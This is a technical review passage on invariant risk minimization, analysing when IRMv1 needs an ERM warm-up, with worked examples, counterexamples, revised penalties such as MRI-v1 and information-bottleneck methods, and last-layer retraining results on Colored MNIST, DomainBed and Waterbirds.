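The assumption that colour is the better predictor also excludes many realistic tasks. In the model, shape is wrong a quarter of the time and colour adds real information, so any method that minimises training error has to use colour. In animal photographs, shape nearly always determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks where the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly with a linear boundary. Linear classifiers trained by gradient descent still relied on the spurious feature, which Nagarajan et al. traced to geometric and statistical skews that the spurious correlation produces in the data. Theorem 4.1 includes neither skew, so its explanation of why ERM relies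 more on colour than on shape is probably only one of several.

### A heavy penalty from a random start

Theorem 4.2 is about training with IRMv1 and no warm-up. Let $C^e$ be the slope that IRMv1 squares in environment $e$, and let $\mathbf c(t)$ be the list of these slopes after training time $t$. Provided that $\sigma_0$ is small enough and

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sigma_0\,|\mathcal E|^{3/2}},$$

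where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments, then with high probability, after a time $T$ of order $\log(1/\epsilon)/(\eta\lambda\lambda_0)$,

$$\|\mathbf c(T)\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \gamma^{inv}_{j,r}(T)=o(1),\qquad \gamma^{spu}_{j,r}(T)=o(1).$$

This means that the network satisfies the penalty almost perfectly but has learned next to nothing about either feature. The $o(1)$ means that the coefficients tend to zero, which in the proof happens as the input dimension grows. The step size is $\eta$, and $\lambda_0$ measures how much the network's responses differ between environments at the start. The proof shows that the penalty drives the slopes towards zero exponentially, at a rate proportional to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the slopes are close to zero before the filters have changed much. The result holds for any number of environments, and the activation may be nonlinear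 as long as it is smooth, which excludes ReLU.

A worked example with two weights makes the mechanism easier to see. It is not in Chen and colleagues' paper. Take the linear network, drop the noise, and write its output as

$$\text{logit}=a\cdot\text{shape}+b\cdot\text{colour},$$

where shape and colour are $+1$ or $-1$. Use $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.1$ and $0.2$, and start from $a=b=0$. Near zero, the logistic loss of an example is about $\log 2-m/2$, where $m$ is the logit times the label. Averaging over each environment gives slopes of about $-(0.25a+0.4b)$ and $-(0.25a+0.3b)$, so the IRMv1 objective is approximately

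$$2\log 2-0.5a-0.7b+\lambda\big[(0.25a+0.4b)^2+(0.25a+0.3b)^2\big].$$

Call the two brackets $t_1$ and $t_2$. Their sum is $0.5a+0.7b$, so the objective is $-t_1+\lambda t_1^2-t_2+\lambda t_2^2$ apart from a constant. This is smallest when $t_1=t_2=1/(2\lambda)$. The two brackets can be equal only if $b=0$, and then $a=2/\lambda$.

The minimum therefore uses shape and no colour. IRMv1 selects the right feature but gives it a weight of only 0.002 at $\lambda=1{,}000$ and $0.00000002$ at $\lambda=10^8$. (The terms left out of the expansion change the 0.002 by less than 10%.) Near zero, the ordinary loss is linear in the weights and favours larger ones, but the penalty is quadratic with a large coefficient, so the two balance at a very small weight.

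Gradient descent also passes through a classifier that relies on colour before it reaches this minimum. The objective curves about 220 times more steeply in one direction than in the perpendicular one, and the steep direction mixes shape and colour in a ratio of roughly 0.58 to 0.82. Descent reaches the bottom along the steep direction first, arriving near $a=0.66/\lambda$, $b=0.94/\lambda$. There, the classifier follows colour whenever the two features disagree and would score 10% on the Colored MNIST test environment. Shape overtakes colour only after about ten times as long. Progress in the perpendicular direction is slow because only the difference between 0.4 and 0.3 separates the environments. Similar environments have the same effect in Theorem 4.2, where they make $\lambda_0$ small and $T$ long.

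In this noise-free example, even a weight of $2/\lambda$ gives the right sign 75% of the time, which is the best any invariant rule can do. A real network's output has many other sources of variation, which could easily outweigh such a small signal. That would be consistent with the 54% that Zhang and colleagues measured for IRMv1 from a random start.

The same trap exists with squared error. For a linear regression with one invariant and one spurious feature, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) lists the zero predictor among the isolated points where the slopes are zero in both environments.

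This account does not explain why Krueger and colleagues' penalty on differences in loss also relies on a delayed start. In the two-weight example, when both weights are near zero, that penalty depends almost entirely on $b$, so the weight on shape should be free to grow at once. Something else must be hindering real networks, perhaps sampling noise in the penalty or the difficulty of computing shape from pixels.

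### What an IRMv1 step does after ERM

Proposition 4.3 takes up the story at the end of a warm-up. It assumes the linear activation and an ERM run that has converged, so that neither coefficient is still changing at step $t_1$. The slopes in the two environments then cancel, $\sum_e C^e(t_1)=0$, and one step of IRMv1 gives

$$\gamma^{inv}(t_1+1)>\gamma^{inv}(t_1),\qquad \gamma^{spu}(t_1+1)<\gamma^{spu}(t_1).$$

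The main statement is general, but the proof in the appendix covers only $\alpha=0.25$ with $\beta=0.1$ and $0.2$. The two-weight example agrees with the statement for those values. Starting from $a=1.10$ and $b=1.73$, the colour weight falls about twice as fast as the shape weight rises.

Chen and colleagues conclude that IRMv1 "can enhance the learning of invariant features" after sufficient ERM training. One step is weak evidence for that, because the shape weight rises only temporarily. It climbs to about 1.45, then falls back to $\ln 3\approx1.10$, which is both its value after ERM and its value in the rule that uses shape alone. These values are equal because the two features err independently, so shape contributes the same log-odds with or without colour. The weight rises at first because the penalty depends only on the overall scale of the outputs, and a larger shape weight makes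 up for the confidence lost as colour shrinks. In this model, perfect invariance therefore removes colour and leaves the shape weight as ERM set it. This supports the idea that IRMv1 selects features, and does so more strongly than the proposition, though in a setting with no new features to discover.

The simulations match the theorems. They used 2,500 examples in each of the two environments, a starting scale of 0.01 and $\lambda=10^8$, about a thousand times the weight in the original Colored MNIST experiment. Without a warm-up, the slopes went to zero and both coefficients stayed near zero. When training included a warm-up, the invariant coefficient rose and the spurious one fell after the switch to IRMv1.

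Corollary 4.4 covers the case in which ERM has learned colour but hardly any shape. If $\gamma^{inv}(t_1)=o(1)$ and $\gamma^{spu}(t_1)=\Theta(1)$, meaning that the colour coefficient has reached some fixed size, then the next IRMv1 step *lowers* the shape coefficient. This corollary is the least secure of the four results, but it bears most directly on the necessity claim because it implies that IRMv1 cannot recover a feature that ERM barely learned.

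The corollary's condition that the colour weight has "some fixed size" is too loose, because the sign of the effect on the shape weight depends on that size. With $a=0$ in the two-weight example, a heavy penalty lowers the shape weight only while $b$ is below about 1.56. A network that used colour alone and had fully converged under ERM would have $b=1.73$, where the step *raises* the shape weight. The corollary therefore fails for a network that has finished learning colour, though it holds for one that is partway through.

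It is also hard to see how training would produce the starting point, a network that has learned colour but barely learned shape. When ERM starts from zero with the same error rates, the shape weight is never less than about 0.63 times the colour weight. Shape would have to be nearly useless ($\alpha$ close to one half) or harder to compute. The second possibility is the interesting one for real images, and Chen and colleagues mention it as a reason to expect poorly learned features. But they acknowledge that their theory leaves out both the difficulty of a feature and the network's capacity to learn it.

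Stopping the warm-up too early is a more realistic danger, and here the example does support them. If ERM starts from zero and a heavy penalty is applied before the weights reach roughly 0.4 for shape and 0.6 for colour, the next step shrinks both weights. Beyond that point, the step raises the shape weight. So switching to IRMv1 too soon can undo the warm-up, even though ERM was learning both features at a good rate.

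### When the penalty is lighter

All of these results concern a large $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ near zero, IRMv1 behaves like ERM and learns both features, as in Theorem 4.1. Chen and colleagues do not analyse the values in between, so their results do not establish whether a warm-up is necessary or only compensates for too strong a penalty.

The two-weight example is simple enough to solve with the full logistic loss. The table shows where the weights end up after gradient descent with small steps from two starting points.

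| $\lambda$ | Starting from zero: shape, colour | Starting from the ERM solution: shape, colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10, 1.73 | 1.10, 1.73 |
| 100 | 1.43, 0.84 | 1.43, 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.002, 0.000 | 1.22, 0.16 |

At $\lambda=1{,}000$, training from zero stalls at the minimum near the origin, while training from the ERM solution gets close to the invariant rule. At $\lambda=100$ the starting point makes no difference. The minimum near the origin does not exist for $\lambda$ below about 150, so the ordinary loss moves both weights away from zero and the penalty then limits the colour weight. The shape weight ends up larger than the colour weight when $\lambda$ is above about 22. For $\lambda$ between about 22 and 150, IRMv1 with no warm-up reaches 75% accuracy on the Colored MNIST test environment, where ERM would score 10%.

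This is consistent with the necessity claim, because shape was decodable from the beginning. But it weakens a common inference from Theorem 4.2, that IRMv1 can do nothing without ERM before it. If the penalty doesn't constrain the ordinary loss too much, minimising that loss can replace the warm-up during the same run.

A real network may not have such a window. The numbers 22 and 150 come from a network with two weights on two clean signals. A network that must first compute shape from pixels will learn it much later than colour, and a penalty light enough to let shape develop may also be too light to suppress colour. Zhang and colleagues reported failures from a random start, but these don't settle the question, since the smallest penalty weight they tried for IRMv1 was 1,000. A finer sweep between 10 and 1,000, with a probe for shape during training, would test this and take little compute.

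### Later theory

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026), the most direct successor, studies the same question in a small network where both layers learn, so the weight on a feature is a product $\beta=w\theta$ (this $\beta$ is a weight, unlike the error rates above). The paper expands each training objective around zero, a technique borrowed from Landau's theory of phase transitions, in which the lowest powers determine when a magnet first becomes magnetised. The second-order terms determine whether a feature starts to grow, and the fourth-order terms determine how large it gets.

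For squared error, the slope that IRMv1 penalises in environment $e$ is $q_e\beta^2-c_e\beta$, where $c_e$ is the average of feature times label and $q_e$ the average squared feature. Its square is

$$c_e^2\beta^2-2c_eq_e\beta^3+q_e^2\beta^4 .$$

Since $\beta$ is a product of two weights, these are terms of fourth, sixth and eighth order. The ordinary loss contains $-c_e w\theta$, which is of second order and dominates when the weights are tiny. So in this model no value of $\lambda$ prevents a feature from starting to grow. The penalty limits its final size instead. For a pure fourth-order penalty, Wang and colleagues derive

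$$|\beta^\star|=\frac{\big[\,|a|-\mu\,\big]_+}{m+\lambda\gamma},$$

where $a$ is the strength of the feature's correlation with the label, $m$ the curvature of the ordinary loss, $\mu$ the weight decay, $\gamma$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. For large $\lambda$ the weight falls off as $1/\lambda$, just as in the two-weight example.

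This result disagrees in one respect with Chen and colleagues, who write that IRMv1 suppresses feature learning "even at the beginning of the training". Here, learning begins and then halts at a low level. The difference is undetectable at $\lambda=10^8$ but matters at moderate $\lambda$, because the network can still come to use a feature that is small and growing.

The expansion also shows that the leading term of IRMv1's penalty contains $c_e^2$, which measures the strength of the correlation rather than its variation between environments. A lone invariant feature is therefore penalised just as a spurious one is. The higher-order terms bring the penalty back to zero at the best-fitting weight, $\beta=c_e/q_e$, which produces the same kind of hill as on Colored MNIST. From the signs of those terms, Wang and colleagues predict that the weights under IRM should respond non-monotonically to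 $\lambda$ and drop sharply when it becomes large. The fall from 1.43 to 0.002 in the table is a drop of this kind. IRM's response was non-monotonic in their experiments with two-factor networks, but in ReLU networks the pattern at large $\lambda$ varied with the architecture.

The local analysis also extends to the logistic loss, but there it holds only near zero. The theory describes where training ends but, by design, does not cover how a network discovers features, so it can't show whether IRMv1 builds any.

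*The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) studies a method outside the IRM family, and its result challenges the idea that invariance has to be extracted from features that ordinary training found first. The model must recover a matrix from linear measurements of it. The matrix is the sum of an invariant part and a spurious part that changes with the environment. Training starts from almost zero, uses no penalty, and takes each gradient step on data from a single environment with a large step size. Under the paper's assumptions, the model provably learns the invariant part and not the spurious one. If each batch pools the environments instead, the model learns both.

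Near zero, each training step multiplies the model's component along a signal by a factor that depends on the current environment. For an invariant signal the factor is always above 1, so the component grows. Suppose that for a spurious signal the factor is 1.8 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. Pooled training multiplies the component by the average, 1.1, so the model learns the signal. Alternating between the environments multiplies it by $1.8\times0.4=0.72$ every two steps, so the component shrinks toward zero.

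The theorem holds only under severe conditions. Xu and colleagues allow step sizes between $24/M_2$ and $1/(64M_1)$, where $M_1$ is an upper bound on the spurious signal and $M_2$ is a lower bound on its variance relative to its average. A variance cannot exceed $M_1^2$, so this range is empty unless $M_1$ is above 1,536, while the invariant signal has size 1. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, but Colored MNIST is still far from that regime, because colour predicts the label in the same direction in both training environments and its error rate differs by only 0.1. The invariant signal is also linear, as in Chen and colleagues' model, so the network never has to construct it. Within those limits, the theorem shows that differences between environments can steer learning from the first step, without an ERM warm-up or a spurious feature to remove afterwards.

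## Failures with the features available, and revised penalties

The runs that stall under a heavy penalty are weak evidence about whether good features are enough, because the optimiser never reaches the objective's minimum. The counterexamples below avoid this problem because they concern which predictors the objective itself allows or assigns a lower value. In each, the invariant feature is either an input or exactly recoverable from the inputs.

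### A spurious rule with no penalty

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, shape $x_1$ and colour $x_2$, as in the two-weight example. Both bits and the label $y$ take values $\pm1$. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. Shape is therefore the better predictor throughout, and a linear rule $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ can use it directly.

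Take half the squared error as the loss. The slope that IRMv1 squares is then the average of $f(f-y)$. If $b$ is the average of $x_2y$ in an environment (0.6 and 0.5 in training), the slope is

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+1.6\,b\,w_1w_2-0.8\,w_1-b\,w_2 .$$

The rule that uses only shape, with $w_1=0.8$ and $w_2=0$, makes the slope zero. But if $w_1=0.625$, then $1.6\,w_1=1$, so the two terms containing $b$ cancel and the slope is also zero when $w_2=\pm0.331$. So a rule that relies partly on colour has no penalty in either training environment, or in any other with the same noise in shape.

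| Rule | Shape weight | Colour weight | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Shape only | 0.800 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Zero penalty, with colour | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |

(The paper lists 0.28 for ERM at test, but its coefficients give 0.30.) Two of these rules have zero penalty, and the one that uses colour has the lower training loss, so a very large $\lambda$ selects it. A smaller $\lambda$ doesn't help either, because as $\lambda$ rises from zero, the solution moves smoothly from the ERM rule to the zero-penalty rule that uses colour, and relies increasingly on colour.

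The damage is to the model's confidence, not its accuracy. All three rules follow shape whenever shape and colour disagree, so all three score 90% at test. If "help" means higher accuracy, IRM has no room to improve on ERM here, and the example only partly refutes the sufficiency claim.

The failure comes from IRMv1's approximation. When shape is positive and colour negative, the third rule outputs 0.294, but the average label for such inputs is 0.385 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other, which violates the full IRM constraint. IRMv1 constrains only one number per environment, and in that number this underestimate cancels an overestimate on inputs where shape and colour agree. Kamath and colleagues prove that full IRM can find the shape rule in this family from any two distinct environments. IRMv1 selects the wrong rule however many environments are added, as long as colour's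 error rate stays below about 28% in each.

Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper, worked out that the extra solutions exist only when shape disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time under squared error, or less than about 7.7% under logistic loss. The original Colored MNIST, the task IRM is best known for, has 25% label noise, so this failure cannot occur there.

Trained networks only partly reproduce this failure. With the original architecture and a penalty weight held at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps, IRMv1 and ERM had about equally poor test loss. IRMv1 did more visibly worse than ERM in a network that processed the grey digit and the colour in separate branches, which is closer to having both features already available.

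### More spurious features than environments

The linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues applies to the full IRM objective, so no better approximation of that objective would avoid it. The features in their model are Gaussian, with a mean that changes sign with the label. Only the means of the spurious features vary between environments.

Suppose there are two spurious features, grass and bright sky, both with unit noise. For cows, their means are 2 and 1 in the first country, and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, the signs are reversed. Each feature's mean differs between the countries, but the mean of their sum is 3 for cows and -3 for camels in both. The best classifier that uses shape and this sum is therefore the same in both countries, so it satisfies the constraint even though it uses spurious features.

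If shape has a mean of 1 and unit noise, shape alone gives 84% accuracy. Adding the sum raises that to 99% in both training countries, so IRM uses both. In a new country where both spurious means are reversed, accuracy falls to about 7%. By symmetry, ERM learns the same rule, so IRM makes no difference even though shape was available from the start. This example refutes the sufficiency claim in terms of accuracy.

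A third country with means of 1 and 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, because it would average 2 there. In general, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, every non-trivial linear solution ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, and the means are linearly independent, the optimum always uses some combination of spurious features. They also show that a rule with no invariant features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the invariant rule if the stable spurious combination is informative enough.

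Colored MNIST has two environments and one spurious feature, which is just enough environments by this count. Photographs surely have far more spurious features than most datasets have environments. The threshold assumes Gaussian features and exact solutions, so it is only a rough guide for real images, but it suggests that IRM's success on Colored MNIST depends partly on there being only one spurious feature to remove.

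### Failures of the principle

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that behaves differently on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With $d_e$ spurious dimensions and unit noise, most examples lie about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from their mean, so balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ around the training means, with $\epsilon$ a little above 1, contain most training examples. The representation contains only the invariant features for inputs inside these balls and all the features for inputs outside them. The rule applies ERM's classifier to this representation.

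The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-d_e\,\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

which is about four in a million for $d_e=100$ and $\epsilon=2$. The penalty shrinks with the square of this bound. On nearly all the training data, the rule is therefore identical to the ideal invariant one. But if a test environment's mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls and the rule is ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, it gets almost everything wrong.

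This existence proof does not show that gradient descent would find such a rule. Kamath and colleagues also point out that it relies on environments that barely overlap. In Colored MNIST, both colours occur in every environment, so there is no unfamiliar region where the rule could switch. A linear final layer on frozen features could not switch rules in this way either, though it would still face the problem of too few environments. The underlying weakness is in the invariance principle itself, because invariance across the training environments does not constrain predictions on inputs that those environments never produce.

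Full IRM can also select the wrong one of two invariant features. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a fixed relation to the label, but the second is sometimes zero, which makes it uninformative. IRM selects the second feature if it is rarely zero in any training environment. At test time it may almost always be zero, in which case the learned predictor does no better than a constant prediction. A cow's horns would be such a feature if they were visible in most training photographs but out of frame in the test ones.

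A third failure can occur when the invariant feature completely determines the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), argue that this is the usual case for images labelled by people. Suppose shape and colour each take the values $\pm1$, and a rule gives shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0.5. The rule makes no errors in any such environment, so no other classifier can do better and the constraint is satisfied. Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. The rule fails only when colour takes a value outside its training range, such as $-3$ for a positive example.

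IRMv1 can fail in a similar way in large networks. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that the squared slope in each environment is at most a network-dependent constant times the total training loss. A network that fits its training labels well enough therefore incurs almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. For example, if it gives every training label log-odds of 10, the squared slope is about $2\times10^{-7}$. Multiplying this by 91,257, the original Colored MNIST penalty weight, gives only 0.02.

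Finite samples create the opposite problem, because random variation leaves hardly any useful rule exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with a shape error rate of 25% and colour error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, then changed these rates by at most half a percentage point. After the change, only the rule that always outputs zero satisfied IRMv1's constraint exactly. As they raised $\lambda$, the solution at first behaved as it had with the original rates, then dropped abruptly to zero. A moderate penalty can therefore be useful where a stricter one forces the predictor to zero. This is consistent with the non-monotonic response to $\lambda$ that Wang, He and Cui predicted in 2026.

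### A penalty that works from a random start

These failures could mean that IRMv1 is a poor objective and that a better one would need no prior features. The best evidence for this comes from *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022), which proposes a principle called MRI. IRM holds the average label for a given output constant across environments, whereas MRI holds the average output for a given label constant. Its practical version, MRI-v1, penalises differences between environments in the average of output times label.

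For the two-bit rule this average is $0.8\,w_1+b\,w_2$, which differs between environments only if $w_2$ is nonzero. The spurious rule that incurs no IRMv1 penalty is therefore no longer a solution. The penalty also does not rise between zero output and the shape rule, because $w_1$ does not affect it. The ordinary loss can train the shape weight from the first step while the penalty limits the colour weight.

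Huh and Baidya tested both methods on the original Colored MNIST and on Shape-Texture, a task where each image overlays two wave patterns. The orientation of the coarse wave is the invariant feature, and the orientation of the fine wave is the spurious one. They averaged each result over ten random initialisations, and they do not mention a warm-up for MRI-v1 in describing the training.

They applied each constraint in two ways. The first was the usual penalty, with a weight of 10,000. The second was the augmented Lagrangian method, which combines a much smaller penalty with a multiplier that typically starts at zero and grows while the constraint is violated.

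| Method | Colored MNIST: test accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST: test loss | Shape-Texture: test accuracy (%) | Shape-Texture: test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10 | 1.44 | 50 | 1.16 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 23 | 0.69 | 52 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66 | 0.69 | 77 | 0.51 |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 63 | 0.66 | 85 | 0.46 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 65 | 0.64 | 86 | 0.47 |
| Oracle | 74 | 0.58 | 86 | 0.47 |

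With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often ended with outputs near zero, even when Huh and Baidya delayed the penalty until a later phase of training. The test loss was 0.69, the same as for a network that always answers "50%". The accuracy of 23% suggests that the tiny outputs still mostly followed colour, as they did in the two-weight network on its way to the minimum near zero.

The augmented Lagrangian raised IRMv1's accuracy to 66%. It needed no separate period of ERM because its multiplier tightens the constraint gradually. But the test loss on Colored MNIST stayed at 0.69, so the model's probabilities were no more useful than a constant prediction. MRI-v1 was nearly as accurate and had a lower loss, and the choice between the two training methods made little difference to its results.

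These results show that a method in the IRM family can succeed on toy images without a warm-up, which refutes the claim that a warm-up is necessary in practice. The stricter claim, that the invariant feature must already be decodable, is harder to test because, as with the earlier Colored MNIST experiments, a random network may already allow a linear readout of the digit's shape.

Shape-Texture is a better candidate for feature discovery. Its network has a single convolutional layer with only 12 filters, which leaves much less room for useful random features, and MRI-v1 still matched the oracle. Probing the untrained filters could show whether they already contained the useful features, but Huh and Baidya report no such probe. Even if the features were learned during training, the penalty probably did not produce them. The oracle learns the same feature by plain ERM once the fine wave is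 uninformative, so MRI-v1 may have helped by blocking the easier feature while the ordinary loss produced the other.

However, MRI-v1 needs the label proportions and the distribution of the invariant features to be the same in every environment. The small regression problem that Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM doesn't meet this requirement. For the correct rule $\hat Y=X_1$, the average of output times label is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the rule violates MRI-v1's constraint. The only linear rules that satisfy the constraint are uncorrelated with $Y$, and the best of those always predicts zero. MRI-v1's guarantee for linear problems still requires more environments than spurious dimensions.

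Huh and Baidya found no gain in accuracy on real photographs. They trained a small convolutional network on two-class subsets of VLCS, which combines several photo collections, and Terra Incognita, which contains pictures from wildlife cameras at different sites.

| Method | VLCS: test accuracy (%) | Terra Incognita: test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75 | 39 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 74 | 38 |
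| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 71 | 36 |

MRI-v1 lowered the test loss on both datasets, from 0.92 to 0.64 on VLCS and from 1.52 to 1.30 on Terra Incognita, so its wrong answers were less confident. Huh and Baidya attribute the lack of improvement in accuracy to environments that overlap too little. The network may also have been too small to learn the animals' features with any method, since accuracy was below 50% on a two-class task.

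### Compressing the representation

Ahuja and colleagues designed their revision for the case in which the invariant feature determines the label. Among rules that predict equally well, they prefer the one whose representation carries the least information, which is called the information bottleneck principle. If shape determines the label and colour agrees with it 90% of the time, a representation of both has an entropy of 1.02 nats, compared with 0.69 for shape alone. Colour alone also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but predicting from it produces errors, so they select shape. In practice, they add the variance of the representation to the loss as a substitute for entropy. The method is called IB-IRM if the loss also includes IRMv1's penalty and IB-ERM if it doesn't.

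With settings tuned on data from the test environment, IB-IRM reached 67.7% accuracy on the original Colored MNIST, compared with 67.0% for IRMv1, 16.8% for ERM and 70.4% for the oracle. With settings tuned on the training environments, IB-IRM scored 18.4%, IRMv1 16.5% and ERM 17.2%, so neither penalty gave a useful improvement over ERM.

It is unclear whether these runs applied the penalty from a random start. Ahuja and colleagues report training a small network for 500 steps and mention no warm-up. However, all but one of the 25 IRMv1 penalty weights they tried were about 750 or more, and weights of 1,000 or more failed from a random start in Zhang and colleagues' runs. Ahuja and colleagues built on the original IRM code, so they may have inherited its delayed penalty.

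Another version of the test has ten digits and no label noise. Colour always matches the digit in one training environment, matches it 90% of the time in the other, and is random at test. IRMv1 scored 61.5%, barely above ERM's 60.3%. IB-ERM and IB-IRM both scored 71.8%, so the invariance penalty added nothing to the improvement from compression. The oracle scored 99.0%, so all four methods left much of the information in the digit's shape unused.

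Their experiments on real images either started from pretrained features or introduced the penalty gradually. For Terra Incognita, they used a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and varied how long they waited before applying the penalty. IRMv1 scored 54.6% and ERM 49.8%, though ERM's standard deviation over three runs was 4.4 points. IB-ERM, which has no invariance penalty, did best at 56.4%. For COCO, a set of photographed objects placed on coloured backgrounds, they raised the penalty steadily over the first 200 epochs. IRMv1 did worse than ERM (18.5% against 22.7%), IB-IRM scored 25.1%, and IB-ERM again did best at 31.7%.

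Compression selects features by discarding information. Sparse IRM (Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also does this, using a sparsity constraint. Yoshida and Slavakis cite it for evidence that over-parameterised networks can satisfy IRMv1 and still depend on spurious features. Sparsity reduces a network's capacity to do this, but does not give it a new way to find the invariant feature.

### Two penalties from 2025

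Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the squared-slope penalty with one based on the slope's absolute size, and use a second network to set the penalty weight. The main network minimises the total loss while the second maximises the penalty term. Because the penalty is never negative, each update of the second network pushes the weight up for the current features. This partly automates a rising schedule, but it doesn't remove the need for a warm-up. On their simulated data, the two networks start training against each other only at epoch 2,001, after an initial period with a different schedule.

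Their test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, uses features from a pretrained ResNet-18 with a small trainable network on top. The task is to recognise smiles when smiling correlates with gender. Mean accuracy rose from 76.3% with IRM to 79.5% with the new penalty, and accuracy in the worst environment rose from 74.1% to 75.6%. They compare seven methods but not ERM, so the results show an improvement over IRM without establishing whether either penalty improves on ERM.

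Yoshida and Slavakis try to compensate for having few environments by constructing new ones, extrapolating beyond the differences between those they have, and penalising the worst case. This requires a penalty that is linear in the data distribution, so they square the gradient for each example before averaging. In their experiments on synthetic data and four image datasets, this improved accuracy over other IRM variants.

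With noisy labels, however, the change also penalises the correct rule. On Colored MNIST, the ideal shape rule has no IRMv1 penalty because the slopes for correct and flipped labels cancel. When each example's slope is squared separately, they cannot cancel, and the same rule has a penalty of about 0.23 in each environment. A predictor that always outputs zero still has no penalty, so a heavy weight on the revised penalty would shrink even a perfectly invariant predictor towards zero. The same pull towards zero keeps IRMv1 from learning from a random start.

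## Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network

In the counterexamples above, the invariant feature was available from the start. For photographs, we first need to know whether ordinary networks compute it at all. The usual test is last-layer retraining, a form of the linear probe described earlier. Researchers freeze the features of an ERM network and fit a new final layer, using either data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label or data from the new environment. Two groups independently ran such tests in 2022, and both found that ERM's features were much better than its predictions.

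### A classifier fitted with help from the test domain

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether networks fail in new environments because they learn the wrong features or because they put a bad linear classifier on top of good ones. They used DomainBed, a suite of datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, sketches and clip art of the same kinds of object. Each domain serves as an environment, and a model is trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they found that carefully implemented ERM achieved state-of-the-art performance on all seven datasets.

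Rosenfeld and colleagues compared three procedures:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains and test it as usual.
2. Freeze the features of that network and fit a new linear classifier on images from all the domains, including the test domain.
3. Fine-tune the whole network on all the domains.

They call the second and third procedures "cheating" because a method normally has no access to the test domain. They still always tested on images held out of training. In the third procedure, the environment does not change between training and test, so its accuracy indicates the best one could hope for.

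Retraining the linear classifier beat the best methods of the time by 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to retraining the whole network and sometimes did better, though on a few domains it fell about 5 points short.

A linear classifier trained on labelled images from the test domain was much less accurate on the pretrained ResNet-50 than on the same network after fine-tuning with ERM. Both versions pass 2,048 features to the final layer, so the number of features and the test-domain labels cannot alone explain the fine-tuned network's higher accuracy. Fine-tuning with plain ERM must therefore have discovered useful features, in the sense of making them more decodable, even in a domain that the fine-tuning never included. The control does not rule out a large contribution from pretraining, since every network in the experiment started from pretrained weights.

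The experiment also does not establish that the features are invariant. It used a single classifier for all the domains, but that classifier had so many features that it could use one set for sketches and another for photographs. It would then score well in every domain even if no feature worked in all of them.

### Birds on mismatched backgrounds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran their test on data where they knew the spurious feature. Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is the spurious feature, and it matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images (95%). The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and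 background in the test set.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights, on each of several versions of the data. Before any retraining, they tested each network on the usual images and on images of birds with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, usual test images (%) | Worst-group accuracy, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
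| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it usually misclassified them. Surprisingly, on images with no background, it recognised birds nearly as well as a network trained on birds alone.

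They then retrained the last layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training image, reached 91.4%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. *Complexity Matters* found that, in small networks, the retrained layer puts much less weight on the neurons that carry the spurious feature, relative to those that carry the core one.

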